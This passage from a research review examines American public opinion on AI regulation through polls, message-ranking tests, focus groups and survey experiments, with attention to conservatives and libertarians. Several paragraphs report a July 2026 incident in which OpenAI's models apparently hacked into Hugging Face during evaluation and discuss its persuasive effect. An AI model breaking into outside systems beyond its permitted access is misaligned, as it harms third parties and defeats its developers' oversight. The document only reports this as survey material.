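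Opponents of regulation in this survey differed in their attitudes to AI itself. Individualists favoured its use more than others did. Conservatives favoured its use less and expected less benefit from it, but they were also less supportive of government regulation.

The results for egalitarianism fit the theory of cultural cognition badly. Under the theory, egalitarians should be suspicious of new commercial technologies, but here they expected more personal benefit from AI than other people did and were more willing to see it used. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have seen automated decisions as fairer than human ones. Views of AI were much less settled in 2021 than they are now, and egalitarians who have since watched AI companies grow rich may have changed their minds.

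A second sample, of 425 students on a graduate AI course, gives a little evidence about people who work with the technology, since most of the students had jobs in computing. They were far more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but they were less individualistic and supported government regulation just as much. They all attended one American university and many were foreign nationals, so they cannot represent the whole industry.

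The seven-country survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* seems to contradict the American study. In December 2025, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg asked 14,239 people to rate their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. Americans averaged 5.4. After accounting for other differences between respondents, people on the left scored only 0.13 points higher than people on the right. People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher than those with low trust. Neither difference was statistically clear.

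This null result is relevant because the "left-right" measure is closer to attitudes to the state than its label suggests. It combines three questions, on income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibilities. People who prefer private ownership and a smaller role for government were apparently almost as willing as others to agree that AI needs regulation.

The two studies' results most likely differ because of their wording. "AI requires regulation" leaves open who should regulate it, so a free-market conservative could agree while thinking of industry standards. "Regulated by the government" rules out that interpretation.

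Another part of the seven-country survey supports this explanation. Respondents compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, which varied in their purpose (safety or innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and whether the rules would be national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. On average they also preferred governments to firms, by a much smaller margin, and this preference was stronger among people who trusted their government. Trust therefore made a difference once the survey specified who would write the rules, but left-right ideology still made very little. Every proposal was a form of regulation, so respondents could not express opposition to all regulation.

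The statistical method may also hide some of the effect of ideology, because Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who perceived similar levels of risk from AI. If solution aversion leads people who dislike the state to see less risk, that comparison leaves out any resulting drop in their support for regulation.

Combining countries could have the same effect, because only 14 per cent of respondents were American and being on the right means something different in China or Brazil. More than 40 per cent of the Americans failed a demanding test of attention, and careless answers make real differences look smaller. But O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had inattentive respondents too, and still found a link with values. The surveys were also more than four years apart, so ideology may have mattered less after AI became familiar.

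Local politicians did change their views as AI became familiar. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in the US in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*). Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. The 25-point rise among Republicans is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if only 150 of them answered each time.

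The survey of officials measured party rather than values, but it separates belief in harm from support for remedies better than most public polls. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about most of AI's likely effects and differed much more about policy. If dislike of regulation had led Republicans to deny the problem, they should have expected fewer harms than Democrats. Officials in both parties seem instead to have expected many of the same harms and disagreed about what to do. However, these were mostly harms such as surveillance and misinformation, not catastrophe, and a conservative may fear surveillance because he distrusts the state.

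Across both years, 72 per cent of the officials favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and 58 per cent favoured stronger antitrust rules, but only 24 per cent favoured a universal basic income. Republicans supported all three policies less than Democrats did.

### Finding the people who object to state control

Party is a very poor predictor of who thinks AI is over-regulated. In Annenberg's summer survey, 9 per cent of Republicans and 8 per cent of Democrats said the government had done "too much" to regulate AI. The sample included 515 Republicans and 643 Democrats, so roughly 46 Republicans and 51 Democrats held this view. A researcher who studied only the Republicans would miss more than half of the people who held it.

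Those 8 or 9 per cent are an imperfect sample of anti-regulatory Americans. Some may have ticked the wrong box, and some Democrats may have been objecting to Trump's attempts to override state laws. The group also leaves out many people who dislike state control, since a libertarian who thought the government had done little so far could have chosen "about the right amount". Rasmussen's 26 per cent, who would let the free market decide, probably include more of these people, but also some who just liked the sound of a free market.

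Neither poll shows what supporters of the free market believe about the danger of AI. In Quinnipiac's survey, 25 per cent of adults were not concerned about AI threatening human survival, almost the same as the share in Rasmussen's who would leave AI to the market. The two groups could be largely the same people, as solution aversion would predict. Or most supporters of the free market could be worried about AI but trust the government even less, as Thiel does. Only a survey that asked the same people both questions could show which is true.

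Such a survey would need to be large. If Rasmussen's figure is right, a pollster would have to interview about 1,150 voters to find 300 who would leave AI to the market. Finding 300 who think the government has already done too much would take about 3,750 interviews. A group of 300 has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. Dividing it equally among libertarians, free-market conservatives, populists and accelerationists would raise the margin for each to about 11 points. The pollster would also have to ask about government before mentioning AI, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did, so that respondents' feelings about chatbots did not affect their answers about government.

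## Message rankings and focus groups on AI risk

Campaigners, think tanks and consultants have tested arguments about AI on the public. In some tests, people rank messages or say whether they agree with them. In others, a moderator plays a script to a small group and records their reactions. None of the tests described here measured what people think of state control, and at best they report results separately for Trump voters, Republicans or conservatives. Two of the four main tests came from organisations that already wanted AI rules, and a third was meant to find a script that would build support for such rules.

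### Choosing the best and worst of four

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about the dangers of AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (mainly human extinction). In October 2025, each of 1,063 Americans recruited online saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The purpose was to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

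Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or best-worst scoring. Each person saw 60 messages in all, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times (1,063 × 60 ÷ 18). A simple score for a message is

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score 500 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.14. Scores range from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to 1, for one always picked as best.

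The method prevents people from calling every message compelling, as they often do when rating messages one at a time. But every round produces exactly one best and one worst, so the scores of the 18 messages must average about zero. A negative score therefore does not mean that a message put anyone off, since some messages will score below zero even if people find all of them convincing.

Chance has little effect on the scores for the whole sample. Each message's score has a margin of error between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on how consistently each person judged the message from one round to the next. If Trump voters were a third of the sample, their margin would be roughly 0.04 to 0.07, so small differences in their ranking could easily be due to chance.

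Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. When the foundation announced an earlier survey, *On the Razor's Edge*, its chief executive said public concern was "about to break into the mainstream". The other two researchers came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In the paper, all four argue that extinction warnings discourage people and that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. The ranking gave them the result they would have hoped for. Their opinions had little room to influence the scoring, but more room to influence the choice of messages.

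### Jobs, children and weapons

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children, which all did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, with existential risk ranked last.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could pull down the average. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the score for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have averaged about zero. The low score for existential risk is also based on only three sentences, and other writers might have produced better ones.

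The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to a focus on security. An attack with such weapons would itself be an AI catastrophe, so the ranking is evidence against opening with extinction, but not against discussing catastrophe with Trump voters. Free-market conservatives accept the state's role in security, so the usual remedies for this danger also conflict less with their principles.

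Jobs may be a worse theme for people who dislike state control than the ranking suggests. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility, a view that individualists would presumably hold more strongly than most. People who want the state to protect jobs may ask for limits on layoffs or a guaranteed income, but neither would do much to stop a dangerous model.

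Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with the people who are easiest to mobilise, rather than with opponents of regulation. One such group, the "World Guardians", is richer and more socially progressive than average, and 60 per cent of its members already think there is too little regulation of AI. Their support could make AI a more prominent issue, but a campaign with mostly progressive supporters could also make the cause look partisan, as happened with climate change.

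The plan also assumes that laws against everyday harms will help prevent catastrophes. For example, public anger over suicides linked to chatbots might lead to compulsory testing and independent audits, which officials could later use to look for greater dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, and that opponents might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic or regulatory overreach.

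### Why a ranking is not persuasion

A ranking shows which message people prefer, but not whether any message changes their minds. Nobody in this test gave an opinion on AI policy both before and after reading the messages, and the test had no comparison group that skipped them.

The message that wins a ranking may not be the one that changes minds. Suppose 70 people in a group of 100 support compulsory testing of AI models and 30 oppose it, and everyone compares a message about children with one about extinction. All 70 supporters and 20 of the opponents prefer the message about children, so it wins 90 to 10. But perhaps it changes nobody's mind, because everyone already knew that chatbots could harm children, while the message about extinction persuades five opponents to support testing. The ranking would look the same if only the message about children had persuaded anyone.

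Forced choices also do not show how worried people are overall. Someone who ranks extinction below unemployment may still be very worried about extinction. When Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological research, asked about 16 concerns over AI, people who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others too, and one general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

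### Statements without their speakers

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The survey used a national sample and larger samples from five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Respondents were asked how far they agreed with statements by public figures, which they saw in random order without knowing who had made them.

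Sixty per cent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Forty-four per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that AI is working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and in favour of a rich elite. Thirty-eight per cent agreed with Sam Altman's hopes for scientific progress, and 35 per cent with David Sacks's call to remove red tape. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation came last, with 32 per cent agreeing and 31 per cent disagreeing.

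None of these statements mentions a catastrophe. The Pope appeals to the consciences of engineers, so a libertarian could agree with him and still oppose any law. Hawley's populist argument about who gains power from AI might appeal to people who distrust both executives and officials, though an accelerationist would probably reject it.

Toscano and Stone's results are less clear than their conclusion that Americans are sceptical of accelerationism. Sacks's statement is the only one of the five about regulation, and 35 per cent of people agreed with it, 21 per cent disagreed and 44 per cent did neither. Because the names were hidden, the test also cannot show how Trump's supporters would respond if they knew that the call for less red tape came from one of his advisers.

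The Institute for Family Studies had a stake in the results. It had already campaigned against preemption, the federal override of state AI laws. When the White House later opposed a Utah bill that would make frontier developers publish safety plans, the institute responded with *Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards*, which drew on responses from the survey's 500 or so Utah voters. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions neutrally, and note that several respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI. But people who volunteer comments tend to have strong feelings, so their complaints are weak evidence that the survey was fair.

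Voters' views on penalties are better evidence of what they think about catastrophe. Toscano and Stone described five kinds of harm and asked whether the company responsible should face "major financial fines or penalties".

| What the AI system does | Voters who support major penalties |
|---|---|
| Persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
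| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters were as willing to punish a company for a rogue AI system or a terrorist attack as for a teenager's suicide. Support for these penalties tended to be higher in the Republican-leaning states than nationally. In the message ranking, by contrast, messages about children ranked far above those about existential risk. A shut-down power plant is much easier to picture than the end of humanity, and a penalty after the event requires no licence or inspection beforehand.

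In an experiment within the survey, each respondent considered a candidate for Congress with a randomly chosen party and one randomly chosen position on AI, then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Trump voters in the 17 states where he did best were less favourable to Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in the most Democratic states were more favourable to them. The title of the Institute for Family Studies summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, generalises from these results.

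A conservative who opposes federal preemption of state AI laws may not want AI regulated. He could want Washington to leave the states alone even if he hoped that his own state would do nothing. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), 33 per cent of Trump voters were unsure when first asked about a moratorium on state AI laws, while 44 per cent opposed it and 23 per cent supported it. Toscano and Stone advise readers to be skeptical of what people say about changing their vote.

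### Company warnings and a real incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups held in late July and again in August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial from moment to moment to show how much they like what they hear. The document does not name the client who paid for the tests. Engagious refines advocacy messages for clients and tells them on its website that after testing they will know "your message will work". Its main conclusion here is that it found a script that builds support for AI safety rules, which was the aim of the tests.

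The script began with present problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to future catastrophes and ended with six proposed rules. In the July sessions, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies develop AI. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives with a recent event. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, while the company was evaluating them (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Many participants were horrified, and warnings of future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering. Most had not heard of the incident,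 although OpenAI had announced it a week before the July sessions. Campaigners therefore cannot assume that an audience knows about such an event from the news.

This result fits the theory that people revise their beliefs sensibly when they get better evidence. Chilson complained that the case for AI doom rests on thought experiments, but a documented break-in is a real event. A listener can also believe it happened without trusting an executive's judgement or motives.

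Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) also found distrust of executives. In it, 1,087 adults answered questions aloud, including one that quoted Musk's warning that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether they trusted him to manage the risk. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him, and several pointed out that he was building AI while warning about it.

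The dial tests are much weaker evidence than Engagious implies, because the consultancy changed several parts of the script at once. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants then mentioned films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have made the script more convincing.

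Engagious does not report how many people took part or any of their dial scores. Suppose each round had 20 conservatives, and the script convinced 6 of them in July and 12 in August. That rise of 30 percentage points would barely exceed its margin of error of about 29 points. If participants could hear one another's reactions, the uncertainty would be greater. A dial records whether people like what they are hearing at that moment, and they may think differently the next day.

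The participants apparently did not hear an opponent explain the incident. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a lesson from it that suits accelerationists. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". An opponent of licensing could use the same break-in to argue that more people should have powerful models. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog with many libertarian readers, also reacted more coolly. Its post *The Hugging Face hack* (2026) remarked that some people were taking the incident "in very dramatic fashion".

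Engagious tested a script for the other side, which promised longer lives, more food, faster growth and endlessly patient tutors for children. Participants believed little of it. But none of the arguments Engagious lists from the script concerns regulatory capture or the danger of a police state, which are among the objectors' stronger points. Thierer's arguments would have been a harder test for safety rules than these promises were.

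### Specific rules and "more regulation"

Conservatives in the dial tests disliked the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, but they were more receptive to specific measures. The script proposed six:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory incident reports from AI companies
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- stronger export controls on AI chips
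- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

Engagious reports that participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Solution aversion does not easily explain this result. If conservatives had doubted the danger in July because they disliked the remedies, they should have rejected the remedies too. They seem more likely to have found the executives' warnings unconvincing and supported the measures for other reasons, such as harm to children. Solution aversion could still explain the doubts of anyone who expected these measures to lead to stricter ones.

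The choice of measures also made agreement easier. Three of the six move decisions away from Washington or restrict exports to foreign rivals, and none requires a licence or a pause. A conservative who supports all six may still oppose the strongest controls. Some conservative men in a focus group worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. These supporters evidently did not share Thiel's fear of global government, but there may have been only two or three of them.

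A larger survey also found that Republicans accept a specific power when the question includes a good reason for it. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a survey of 750 people for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 81 per cent would let the federal government delay a model's release if national security experts had found a serious cyber or biological threat, and 8 per cent said no. The question is worded as if the experts are right, which people who distrust officials usually doubt.

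Rich Thau, the president of Engagious, had already heard similar views from swing voters. In partnership with NPR and the research company Sago, he moderates monthly discussions with people who voted for Biden in 2020 and Trump in 2024 (Engagious, *Swing Voter Project*). *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready* (Lopez, 2026) reports on 12 such voters in North Carolina. They disagreed about Trump but largely agreed that political leaders should do something about AI. One man wanted the technology "shut down", but thought this unlikely and hoped instead that world leaders would regulate it together. Thau thought the voters wanted leaders to act because they felt powerless themselves. People who have recently voted for both parties probably include few committed libertarians, and Lopez warns that counts from such small groups are not statistically significant.

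### What people say without a script

Open-ended questions show which dangers people think of unprompted. Slingshot Strategies, a political consultancy, began by asking how people felt about AI, and the largest group (33 per cent) were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs and misinformation. A 28-year-old Republican in New Jersey said he found AI helpful, but that it could be "very dangerous if we don't use it in the correct way". A few people said that even the builders of AI do not seem to feel in control. Slingshot names no outside client and presents the survey partly as an advertisement for its method, so it had less reason than the campaigners to want a particular answer about AI.

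Few people bring up even the top-ranked concern, jobs, without prompting. When Fox News asked voters to describe their feelings about AI, 5 per cent mentioned a threat to jobs and 1 per cent mentioned fears from science fiction, according to its *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. People react strongly to the threat to jobs once someone describes it. In Slingshot's survey, 48 per cent expressed fear or firm opposition when asked about job losses, but the question had just quoted an AI executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear.

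Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concrete messages work better than abstract ones, but a concrete example seems to help whichever side it supports, so it can also reduce opposition to AI. People in Slingshot's survey leaned against the use of AI in war when asked about it in general terms, but a plurality approved when told that the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran.

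Slingshot Strategies also raised the danger of the government's own use of AI, which ought to interest people who distrust the state. Respondents heard that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted the company. Slingshot says the refusal won praise across party lines, although all the praise quoted in its announcement comes from Democrats. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a theme about government abuse of AI. Libertarians might have ranked such a message above those about jobs and children, but it would also give them another reason to keep AI out of officials' hands.

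### Do warnings of extinction fail?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect extinction warnings to fail: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI warnings.

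They also point out that few people search online for "AI extinction", even after famous scientists sign public warnings, while searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news reports about a teenager's death. But people search for details of news stories, and they can fear extinction without looking it up. The lack of a mass movement after three years of warnings also doesn't prove that the warnings failed, since nobody knows how much support AI rules would have had without them.

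The ranking is better evidence, but the paper's abstract overstates it by reporting that existential risk came last in every demographic group. In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. A campaigner who wants the general public to sign a petition still has good reason to begin with another subject. The ranking is much less useful for changing the minds of people who oppose state control, because the study did not identify them or measure whether anyone's mind changed.

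Trippenbach and colleagues discuss one apparent exception to their theory. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film, affected public opinion although it was about nuclear war, an enormous disaster that had never happened. They explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, so they could imagine something worse. By the same reasoning, an extinction warning might do better once people know of a real case in which AI models acted against their developer's wishes. The ranking took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the extinction messages could not mention that incident.

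The incident is a far smaller precedent than Hiroshima. Nobody died, and a listener can believe that an AI model hacked a company without believing that a future model could kill everyone. A randomised experiment could give some conservatives an extinction warning alone, others the same warning with an account of the incident, and a third group neither. If only the people who read the account became more worried than the third group, that would suggest earlier extinction messages failed probably because they lacked evidence, rather than because listeners refused to think about death.

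## Randomised experiments on AI messages

Most of the main randomised experiments on AI messages compared people who read a text about AI with people who read nothing. They show that such texts can change what the average person believes about AI, but have much less effect on support for regulation. None of the main experiments tested an extinction warning with and without a real incident. Few report results for conservatives, and only one of those described here reports results for people with an individualist worldview.

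### Warnings of extinction

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all Americans except 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening human existence. Other groups read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ between groups.

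The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Both effects remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, needed because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. On a ten-point version of the question, the effect in the third experiment was 0.31 points and was not significant after the correction.

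The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction headlines distracted people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

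In every group, people thought AI less likely to cause an existential disaster than present harms. This agrees with the ranking test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about existential risk came last. But the headlines still made people take existential risk more seriously, so messages about a subject people find less compelling can change their beliefs.

The samples were balanced for ideology, but the article gives no separate results for conservatives. It also focuses on beliefs about risk, although the first experiment included a petition for responsible AI development and the second included questions about support for AI policies.

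A very short warning about AI seems to have little effect on support for developing it. In an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, 58 per cent of people who read no argument supported the development of AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who read one sentence about its dangers, including that it "could spell the end of humanity".

### From beliefs to support for rules

In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment that used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article promised better diagnoses, safer communities and personalised teaching. The other covered the same subjects but warned of serious errors, surveillance and students who might no longer learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI.

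Readers of the critical article rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than the control group did. They rated the importance of federal regulation only 0.21 points higher. The favourable article improved people's expectations of AI by 0.4 points but did not make them think regulation was less important. These averages do not show whether the warning about surveillance raised or lowered support for regulating AI among people who distrust the federal government.

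Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar gap between effects on beliefs and effects on policy support. Their 2,142 American participants read about AI's electricity use, read about the energy AI could save in buildings, or read nothing. On scales from −100 to 100, reading about electricity use lowered the belief that AI is good for the environment by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points.

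In both experiments, the effect on support for regulation was at most about a quarter of the effect on beliefs. The comparison is rough, because answers to one question may vary more than answers to another. Support also had less room to increase, because people who read nothing already favoured stricter environmental rules, with an average of 42. But the pattern is probably real, because the experiments on climate messages showed it too.

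Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, also tested whether people would act. Their preregistered experiment ran in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans. Some participants read a short speech by an invented politician, and others read none. Those who read the speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they probably read it more closely than voters read most campaign material.

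The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised that "misplaced fears" would not stop technology. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and riches for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. None mentioned a catastrophe. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, chose any policies they liked from a list of nine, and said whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the speeches.

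The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who read no speech. A dagger marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Who answered | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | Americans | −5.7† | +2.8 | +6.3† |
| Chooses stronger rules for big technology companies, or their break-up | Americans | +2.5 | +5.6† | +3.0 |
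| Would sign a petition | Americans | −5.1† | −5.1† | +2.4 |
| Would sign a petition | All three countries | −3.0† | −3.5† | +0.8 |
| Would sign a petition | Individualists in all three countries | −1.6 | −3.9† | +3.0 |

The pessimistic speech made Americans more likely to want politicians to act. But it raised support for rules on technology companies barely more than the optimistic speech did. Reading about AI may have led people to choose more policies from the list, whichever speech they read. A campaign that makes people want action on AI may not make them want the particular controls it proposes.

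Optimism may help opponents of regulation mainly by making supporters of regulation less active. Among Americans, the optimistic speech reduced willingness to sign the petition for protecting workers by 5.2 points, which accounts for the whole fall in signing. It did not make people more willing to sign the petition for promoting AI. The speech also reduced demand for intervention, whereas the favourable news article did not change support for regulation, possibly because the speech argued directly against fears of AI and the article only described benefits.

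About 43 per cent of participants in the three countries said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent signed one on Change.org. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found that those who had read different speeches no longer differed in the policies they wanted.

### Did the speeches divide people?

Battiston and colleagues wanted to explain why AI had not become a strongly partisan issue. At the time of their experiment, the main parties in all three countries rarely mentioned AI in their programmes, and party leaders rarely mentioned it on Facebook.

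The speeches mostly changed the minds of people who initially disagreed with them. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic speech increased worry about lost jobs mostly among optimists. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced speeches both increased the share who chose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that a party has little to gain from campaigning on AI, because it brings voters closer together and makes them less likely to act.

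This convergence gives some reason to hope that explaining AI won't divide the public the way balanced information about nanotechnology did in the experiment by Kahan's group. But it arises partly because people who already give lost jobs as a reason for intervention cannot start doing so after a speech, so a pessimistic speech has more room to change optimists' answers. Speeches also polarised people over 65 and those who already had negative feelings about technology.

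The explanation also depends on the politician having no party. Voters who hear a real speech about AI usually know the speaker's party, and may respond to that more than to the argument.

Left-right ideology made no significant difference to how people responded. The results for individualists are more useful, because Battiston and colleagues identified them with questions from Kahan's cultural cognition research. Among the 5,303 individualists, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign a petition by 3 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 6.7.

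The speech promised government action to protect workers and did not noticeably put individualists off, which is fairly good evidence against a backlash. It is much weaker evidence that the speech won them over, because the petition they had in mind could have been any of the three, and the increase for the petition to protect workers was only 1.8 points, with a margin of error of 2.7. Nearly half of the sample counted as individualists, so many of them probably disliked collective action only mildly. Committed libertarians might have reacted quite differently.

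### Conservatives who distrusted AI

Research from before ChatGPT suggested that conservatives might be more receptive than liberals to warnings about AI. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 400 online workers. All participants read a short introduction to AI that mentioned the worry that it might develop its own goals and "manipulate or hurt humans". More conservative participants saw more risk in using AI for medical diagnosis and driverless cars, and felt less comfortable relying on it.

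In Castelo and Ward's first study, social conservatism was weakly correlated with the perceived risk of AI. The correlation was 0.13 for AI in medical diagnosis and 0.23 for driverless cars, so social conservatism accounted for at most 5 per cent of the variation. For AI in general, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results were similar for fiscal conservatism, which is closer to the views of free-market conservatives. In a later study, conservatives saw more risk than liberals in AI that drives a car, but not in AI that recommends music. Castelo and Ward concluded that conservatives distrust AI when a failure would have serious consequences.

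Newer surveys do not show that conservatives worry more about AI. Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned in 2025, and by September 2026 Democrats were much more likely to say that AI was developing too fast. These surveys recorded party and covered AI in general, whereas the clearest differences in perceived risk in 2021 were about specific uses, so conservatives may still be warier of driverless cars or automated diagnosis. But a campaign should not rely on the 2021 finding to predict that they will worry more than others about an AI catastrophe.

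Castelo and Ward also tried moral reframing, but to make conservatives more favourable to AI in health care. In one experiment, participants read either that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity meant for conservatives, or that it would give people more equal access to care, an appeal to fairness. Average support among 54 conservatives was 6.76 after the purity argument and 6.51 after the fairness argument, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 250 liberals were less supportive after the purity argument (7.07) than after the fairness argument (7.90).

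In a second experiment, 188 self-described conservatives read one of two arguments for AI. One appealed to purity, tradition and patriotism, and the other to fairness and care. Support averaged 6.23 after the first and 6.26 after the second. Because everyone read an argument for AI, the experiment cannot show whether both raised support equally or neither had any effect.

Even a successful result would have had limited relevance to regulation. Anti-regulatory audiences resist the new state power that AI controls involve, and a conservative can come to trust AI in hospitals without accepting any such power.

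### Why a null result among conservatives may mean little

Both reframing experiments included too few conservatives to reliably detect even an effect as large as the one newspaper articles had on climate sceptics' beliefs, described earlier. The margin of error was about 0.55 standard deviations for the 54 conservatives in the first experiment and about 0.29 for the 188 in the second. The effect of the newspaper articles was smaller than either margin.

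Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each of two groups, or 788 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Roughly a quarter of voters told Rasmussen that they would leave AI to the free market. If the same share of the public opposes state control of AI, researchers comparing two texts would need an ordinary sample of about 3,150 people to include 788 opponents and detect the same effect among them.

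Showing that a message works differently on opponents is harder still, because researchers must compare two effects and both are uncertain. If the message moves everyone else by 0.2 standard deviations and opponents not at all, the sample they need is

788 ÷ (0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4,200

If the message works half as well on opponents as on everyone else, the difference between the two effects is only 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people, or about 16,800.

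Suppose researchers run a survey experiment on 1,000 people, 250 of whom oppose regulation, and the message has the same effect of 0.2 standard deviations on everyone. They have almost a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect in the whole sample, but only about a 35 per cent chance among the opponents. They would therefore be likely to report, wrongly, that the message persuades the public but not opponents of regulation.

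*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that studies how to communicate social issues, reports three survey experiments conducted with 7,867 people between July 2022 and March 2023. The experiments tested 32 messages, comparing people who read each one with a group that read nothing, so each group had only about 225 people. About 90 of those were Republicans or leaned Republican. A comparison between two groups of 90 has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 standard deviations, so the experiments can give only rough estimates of how Republicans responded to each message.

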